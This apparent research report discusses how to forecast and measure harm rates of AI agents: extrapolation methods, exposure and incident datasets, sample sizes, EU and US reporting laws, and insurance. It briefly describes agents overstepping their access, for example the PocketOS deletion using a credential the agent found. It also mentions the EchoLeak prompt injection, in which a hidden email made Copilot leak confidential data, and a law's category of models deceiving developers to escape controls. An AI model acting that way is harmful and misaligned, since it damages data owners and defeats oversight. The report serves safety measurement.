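Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got much worse results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example with a large error, they fitted the line to 250 messages, and the forecast for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

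In their analysis, random noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high. But the line is too low if the scores curve upwards beyond the test, or if real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of request that the test lacks. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, while a million real requests would include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst cases do fall on the line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, one of which required an agent to cross a grid without stepping on traps.

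Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolating by finding the most severe replies in a sample, searching similar requests for even more severe replies, and repeating this while tracking how rare each stage is. If each stage keeps one request in ten, three stages reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. But the requests come from a mathematical construction, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues say the results aren't estimates of how often such replies occur in real use.

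### More volume, new tasks and new permissions

Deployment simulation estimates an average rate for known traffic, while Jones and colleagues' method estimates how bad the worst request gets as traffic grows. Changes in use affect the two estimates differently.

| Change | Deployment simulation | Jones and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the volume, same mix of tasks | Same rate, ten times as many cases | The worst case moves up the line |
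| More of a known risky task | Correctable by reweighting the sample | The line needs fitting again to the new mix |
| A new kind of task | Missing from the sample | May lie far above the line |
| New permissions | Old records lack the new actions | Every elicitation probability may change |

A shift in the mix of known tasks is the easiest change to handle. If users gain experience and hand over more work on live systems, a forecaster can keep a separate rate for each kind of task and change only the weights.

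Forecasting is harder for new kinds of task. Williams and colleagues roughly gauged the effect by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of recent ones. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, a surprisingly small increase given the age of the conversations. But these were all chats, and starting to handle payments changes an agent's work much more than new topics change a chatbot's.

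Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke that assumption in a game where users try to get a password out of a model. When they fitted the line only to the mildest kind of attempt and then forecast the results of the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

When an agent gets new permissions, such as access to a new tool, old records contain no examples of how it uses them. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do. A developer could add the new tool to the replayed jobs and simulate the tool's responses, but the users in those records wrote their requests for an agent that didn't have it. Jones and colleagues' method would require the developer to measure the elicitation probabilities again with the new tool and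 fit a new line.

Permissions can also change how much harm the same misbehaviour causes. If an agent's owner moves it from a test copy of a database to the live one, a forecast of its attempted deletions could stay accurate while real losses rose from zero.

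## The data needed to estimate agent harm rates

Calculating an agent harm rate requires matching records of losses with records of use. Up to four parties hold parts of those records: the model provider, the maker of the product built around the model, the firm that deploys the agent, and the victim.

### A minimum dataset

A monthly table would be enough to measure exposure. Each row would give the number of tasks, tool calls and hours of running time for one combination of permissions, approval setting, domain of work and model version. Three levels of permission, three approval settings, five domains and four model versions would make 180 rows, none containing a prompt, file name or customer name.

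| Exposure field | Best holder | Collected now? | Main obstacle to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Product maker | Sessions and prompts, but with no agreed definition of a task | Commercial secrecy |
| Tool calls | Product maker | Yes, in session logs | Commercial secrecy |
| Running time | Product maker | Yes, for some products | Commercial secrecy |
| Permissions | Deploying firm | Approval rules and installed tools, but seldom what the credentials open | Security, since the list would help attackers |
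| Approval setting | Product maker | Yes, for some products | Little |
| Domain of work | Product maker or model provider | Estimates from AI classifiers | Privacy |
| Model version | Model provider | Yes | Little |

Permissions and approval settings can change during a task. Each tool call can go in the row for the settings in force at the time, but assigning a whole task to one row requires a rule, such as using the broadest access and the weakest approval setting that applied at any point in the task.

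Counting harms requires a case definition that two people would apply in the same way. For example, a task could count as harmful if the agent's actions helped cause an injury, the permanent loss of data that somebody needed, an outage of at least an hour, or a financial loss of at least $1,000. Counting harmful tasks, rather than victims or news stories, gives the numerator and denominator the same unit. The PocketOS incident would count as one harmful task because of the 30-hour outage, and the severity field would list the rental businesses that lost access. Near misses would go in a separate field.

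| Harm field | Best holder | Collected now? | Main obstacle to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a harm occurred | Deploying firm or victim | Rarely in a consistent form | Reputation and legal liability |
| Severity | Victim, sometimes an insurer | In some claims and public cases | Confidentiality |
| Cause | Product maker and deploying firm together | In some companies' own investigations | Confidential prompts, deleted logs |
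| Permissions, approval, domain and model version | Product maker and deploying firm | In logs, if someone can match the harm to a session | Privacy, deleted logs |

Analysts should record each harm under the date the agent acted, since a leaked file may go undiscovered for months. They would also have to wait a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, before treating a month's harm count as nearly complete.

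### Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's incident records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has the most detailed proposal for recording the cause of a harm. It would let investigators test three kinds of explanation. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the job, such as vague instructions, excessive access or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors, a term that doesn't assume agents think like people, are visible mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan.

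Under the proposal, an incident report would give the exact model and system version, the tools the agent used, what each tool let it do, and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the more sensitive material and give it to investigators on request. That material would include complete inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, a log of changes to each version, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

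They would also record how the agent gained access to a tool. Ezell and colleagues list credentials from the user, credentials from the developer and accounts that the agent created itself. The list should probably also include credentials that the agent found. Without that option, a report on the PocketOS case could have made the account-wide token look like a permission somebody had granted.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates what public information leaves out. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public accounts don't show whether the model misidentified the hidden text as a user request or correctly identified it as outside text and followed it anyway. The distinction matters for forecasting because the next model update may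 affect the two errors differently.

Providers also delete logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. A firm that discovers a leak after six weeks may therefore find that the provider has no record of the session. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention where agents handle risky work, such as financial decisions. For estimating rates, it would be cheaper to delete the text on schedule but keep a short record of each session for a year or two, with its model version, approval setting, permissions and number of tool calls.

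The proposal is about finding causes, so it doesn't ask for counts of uneventful tasks. It would be much more useful to forecasters if it also asked for the same short record for a random sample of ordinary tasks. Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a case-control study. Suppose a fifth of ordinary tasks run with broad permissions, and broad permissions double the odds of harm. Comparing 100 harmful tasks with 400 randomly chosen ordinary ones would give roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The study would give only a relative rate, because an absolute rate also requires the total number of tasks.

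### Publishing counts without exposing users

Providers already publish statistics about conversations that their researchers can't read. In Anthropic's method, an AI model classifies tool calls, and researchers publish statistics only for groups with enough customers. Providers could use this method to fill in the domain column of the exposure table.

Aggregating data doesn't fully protect sensitive information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that attackers have recovered such information from data that organisations had aggregated or stripped of names.

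*Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise to each published number, scaled to the largest difference any one customer could make. At one common setting, the average size of the noise equals that difference. If a row of the table covers 10 million tasks and no customer contributes more than 10,000, the noise averages 0.1% of the total. If the row also has three harms, from three customers, the noise averages one harm, or a third of the total. Providers could therefore publish task counts with strong privacy protection and almost no loss of accuracy, but the same method would make small harm counts nearly useless. For harm records, a trusted body needs to see the exact numbers and publish only totals large enough to protect customers' privacy.

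### How many tasks a study needs

By the rule of three, 300,000 tasks without harm would show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000, provided the operator would have detected every harm. A smaller study could not establish this bound at that confidence level, and even an agent with a true harm rate of 1 in 200,000 would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without causing harm.

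Detecting a change takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate *r* has doubled, with the usual 5% significance threshold, an analyst needs roughly this many tasks in each period:

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r + 2r) / r² ≈ 23.5 / r

If *r* is 1 in 100,000, that is about 2.4 million tasks before the change, with about 24 harms, and about 2.4 million tasks after it, with about 47 harms.

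| Aim | Tasks needed if records include every harm | Tasks needed if records include half |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below 1 in 100,000, with no recorded harms | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Show the same with one recorded harm | 470,000 | 950,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing it, if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | 1.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million per period | 4.7 million per period |

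An analyst who knows that half of all harms go undetected can compensate by doubling the number of tasks observed. If an operator assumes it detects every harm but actually detects a tenth of them, it will conclude from 300,000 tasks with no recorded harm that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, when the data only rule out rates above 1 in 10,000.

A change in detection between the two periods is a bigger problem, because it can look like a doubling of the harm rate or hide a real one, and a larger sample won't correct it.

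Software can't be relied on to find every harm. According to an analysis cited in *Open Problems*, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Agent harms differ from those incidents and may be harder to detect, because a wrong payment can look like a normal one to the software that made it.

Reviewing randomly chosen tasks would not help much. If 1 in 100,000 tasks caused harm, reviewers would expect to find 0.1 harms in 10,000 tasks. They would find more by concentrating on tasks with warning signs, such as deletions, restored backups or user complaints. If these made up 1% of tasks but contained 80% of harms (both figures are illustrative), reviewing 10,000 of them would find about eight harms. The other 20% of harms would rarely be found, so the estimate would need to allow for them.

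The number of companies the tasks come from also matters. Suppose companies' true rates vary with an overdispersion parameter of 1, so their standard deviation equals their mean, and the analyst compares a different set of companies in each period. If each company contributes 1,000 tasks, detecting a doubling still takes about 2.4 million tasks per period, from roughly 2,400 companies. If each contributes 100,000, it takes about 6.3 million tasks per period, from 63 companies. Following the same companies through both periods would reduce the number of extra tasks needed, because a company that is careless in one period is probably careless in the other.

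Filling all 180 rows with 300,000 tasks each would take 54 million tasks, about a quarter of the 200 million weekly sessions in the earlier illustration of 40 million users. Rare combinations would fill slowly. A regression needs fewer tasks if the effects of permissions, approval, domain and model version multiply, because it then estimates only 12 coefficients instead of 180 separate rates. Agents already do enough tasks to provide this data, but reliable records of the harm from those tasks are scarce.

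### What current laws collect

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring both kinds of record. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must monitor them after release under Article 72 and report serious incidents under Article 73. As *Open Problems* sets out, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
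- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

The start date for the duty to report has become confusing. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which introduced draft guidance and a reporting template, said it would apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards were late. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026 for the monitoring and reporting articles, but delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for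 AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms those dates.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* nevertheless lists both duties as applicable since August 2026 to AI in regulated products. These duties depend on a classification that is not yet in force, so providers seem unlikely to owe them yet, and authorities will probably receive few of these reports before December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

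Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have a separate duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that the Commission's draft guidance doesn't cover this duty. Mengesha and colleagues add that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

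California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only large developers and much rarer events. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, even if nobody suffers a loss. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York dropped its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and adopted California's definition.

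Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the bill is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

| Duty | Applies from | Requires harm reports? | Requires exposure counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
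| EU Article 73, high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper; probably December 2027 in practice | Yes, serious incidents | No |
| EU Article 72, high-risk systems | The same | No, it requires monitoring | Not specified |
| EU Article 55, most capable models | August 2025 | Yes, serious incidents | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, critical safety incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes, the same definition | No |
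| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yes, similar to New York | No such duty reported |

These laws probably wouldn't have required anyone to report the PocketOS deletion, because nobody died, Railway recovered the data, and ordinary coding assistance isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act is the best route to exposure data. Mengesha and colleagues note that it requires providers to collect and analyse relevant data but doesn't specify how. The Commission has to publish guidance by 2 September 2027, with an optional template for monitoring plans. Adding tasks, tool calls, approval settings and model versions to that template would need no new law, but it would cover only high-risk systems. The amended Act also lets the AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data, and it supervises most products whose maker also built the underlying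 model. But the Office may use these powers only to enforce the Act, so it couldn't order a general statistical survey.

Existing reporting systems outside AI law could also help. A&O Shearman notes that European financial firms must already report major IT incidents on standard forms. If an agent disrupts a bank's payments, the bank may report the incident without mentioning the agent. Adding a question about whether an AI agent took the action that caused the incident would take very little effort and would provide data on harms that doesn't depend on news coverage.

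### Choosing how to collect the data

Mandatory reports suit severe harms, which are rare enough for officials to examine each one. They work badly for small losses such as deleted files, because the number of reports would overwhelm both companies and officials. *Open Problems* records the counterargument that minor incidents can add up to a serious problem that no single report would reveal. A sample survey could measure minor incidents without requiring every company to report each one.

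| Design | Harm data | Exposure data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Severe cases | Only if the form asks | Companies may not report |
| Survey of deploying firms | Moderate and severe losses | Firms' own use, preferably from product logs | Firms may not notice or log harms |
| Audited logs | Misbehaviour and near misses, few losses | Nearly complete for the product | Losses often appear only outside the log |
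| Insurance claims | Large losses with amounts | Only if insurers ask about use | Excludes uninsured and small losses |

A survey of 5,000 firms could estimate the harm rate with little sampling error. If each firm's agents complete 40,000 tasks a year, the harm rate is 1 in 100,000, and firms' rates vary as in the earlier example, the survey would cover 200 million tasks and about 2,000 harms. Its 95% margin of sampling error would be about 5% of the estimated rate. Unreported harms would be a far bigger problem. Michigan employers' injury records missed well over half of longer absences, and a similar undercount would make the estimated harm rate less than half the true rate.

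Each firm in the sample could report its harms and authorise the makers of its agent products to send the statisticians its rows of the exposure table, so it wouldn't have to guess how much it used agents. The two sets of figures would then use the same definitions of permission and approval. Statisticians could check the harm count against insurance claims and mandatory reports for the same firms.

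Audited logs are the natural source for the denominator of a harm rate, and they would also show how often safeguards stop a dangerous act. But an auditor who reads a log of a successful file transfer may not learn that the file went to the wrong customer. Logs alone would therefore give a poor estimate of the harm rate, although they would give a good estimate of the misbehaviour rate.

### Insurers without loss histories

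Insurers have a financial reason to collect both halves of the data, but some are trying to avoid the risk instead. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. Policies covering company directors have begun to include AI-specific exclusions. The Doctors Company, a large physician-owned malpractice insurer, has identified AI liability as an emerging risk. These examples concern AI in general, so they don't show how insurers rate agents, and they aren't evidence that agents cause many losses.

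The arithmetic of pricing helps explain their caution. Before adding costs and profit, an insurer needs to charge about

premium = tasks × harms per task × average insured loss

A hypothetical firm that runs a million agent tasks a year, with 25 harms per million tasks and an average loss of $10,000 per harm, should pay an annual premium of $250,000. If the insurer knows the harm rate only to within a factor of ten either way, the right premium could be anywhere from $25,000 to $2.5 million. Charging near the top of that range would drive away careful firms and leave the insurer with careless ones.

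An insurer that doesn't know the harm rate can still limit its loss on a policy by capping the total it will pay in a year, for example at $1 million. Excluding a type of harm is equivalent to setting a cap of zero for it. Even so, 1,000 policies with $1 million caps could cost the insurer $1 billion if one bad model update affected every customer at once.

Insurance claims will eventually improve the estimates, provided insurers also record how much agents are used. American workers' compensation insurers generally base premiums on payroll, so they routinely collect a measure of exposure. An insurer that based premiums on audited agent tasks would do the same. Its data would still omit losses below the deductible and any losses its policies excluded, so widespread exclusions now would reduce the loss data available for future estimates.

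### Objections to collecting the data

Companies will object to the cost, with better reason for harms than for exposure. Software can count tasks and tool calls automatically, but someone has to investigate a loss, estimate its size and decide whether the agent caused it. A survey limits that work to the sampled firms, and a threshold such as $1,000 excludes the smallest cases. However, the threshold would also exclude a fault that costs a million people $5 each.

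Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold exposure data. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish selected usage figures, and Waymo publishes its mileage by city. Detailed counts could still reveal a small vendor's main customer or a sudden loss of business, so statisticians could publish them a quarter late and combine small vendors' figures. Exactly what each customer's agents can access should remain confidential, but forecasters need only the broad permission class.

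Liability is harder to deal with. Ezell and colleagues report that legal uncertainty discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents. A detailed account of how an agent destroyed a customer's data would be valuable evidence if that customer sued. A promise to use the records only for statistics, like the one behind the American census of workplace deaths, would therefore need legal force. It would also have to let victims obtain the original evidence through the courts, so that companies couldn't use the survey to hide it.

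Ezell and colleagues recognise that when records are confidential, outsiders can't hold a company to account for findings they never see. Publishing harm rates for each class of use, and for each large vendor once it has enough harms for a stable estimate, would partly address this.

Publishing those rates would also give vendors a reason to manipulate them. For example, a vendor could lower its harm rate per task by counting every prompt as a task. Requiring vendors to report tasks, tool calls and running time together would make this easier to spot, since calls per task would fall sharply. An auditor could recount the tasks in 1,000 random sessions, enough to estimate the share of miscounted sessions to within about three percentage points. A similar check of the vendor's logs would not find harms that the vendor had left out, so the auditor would have to ask a sample of customers what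 they had lost.
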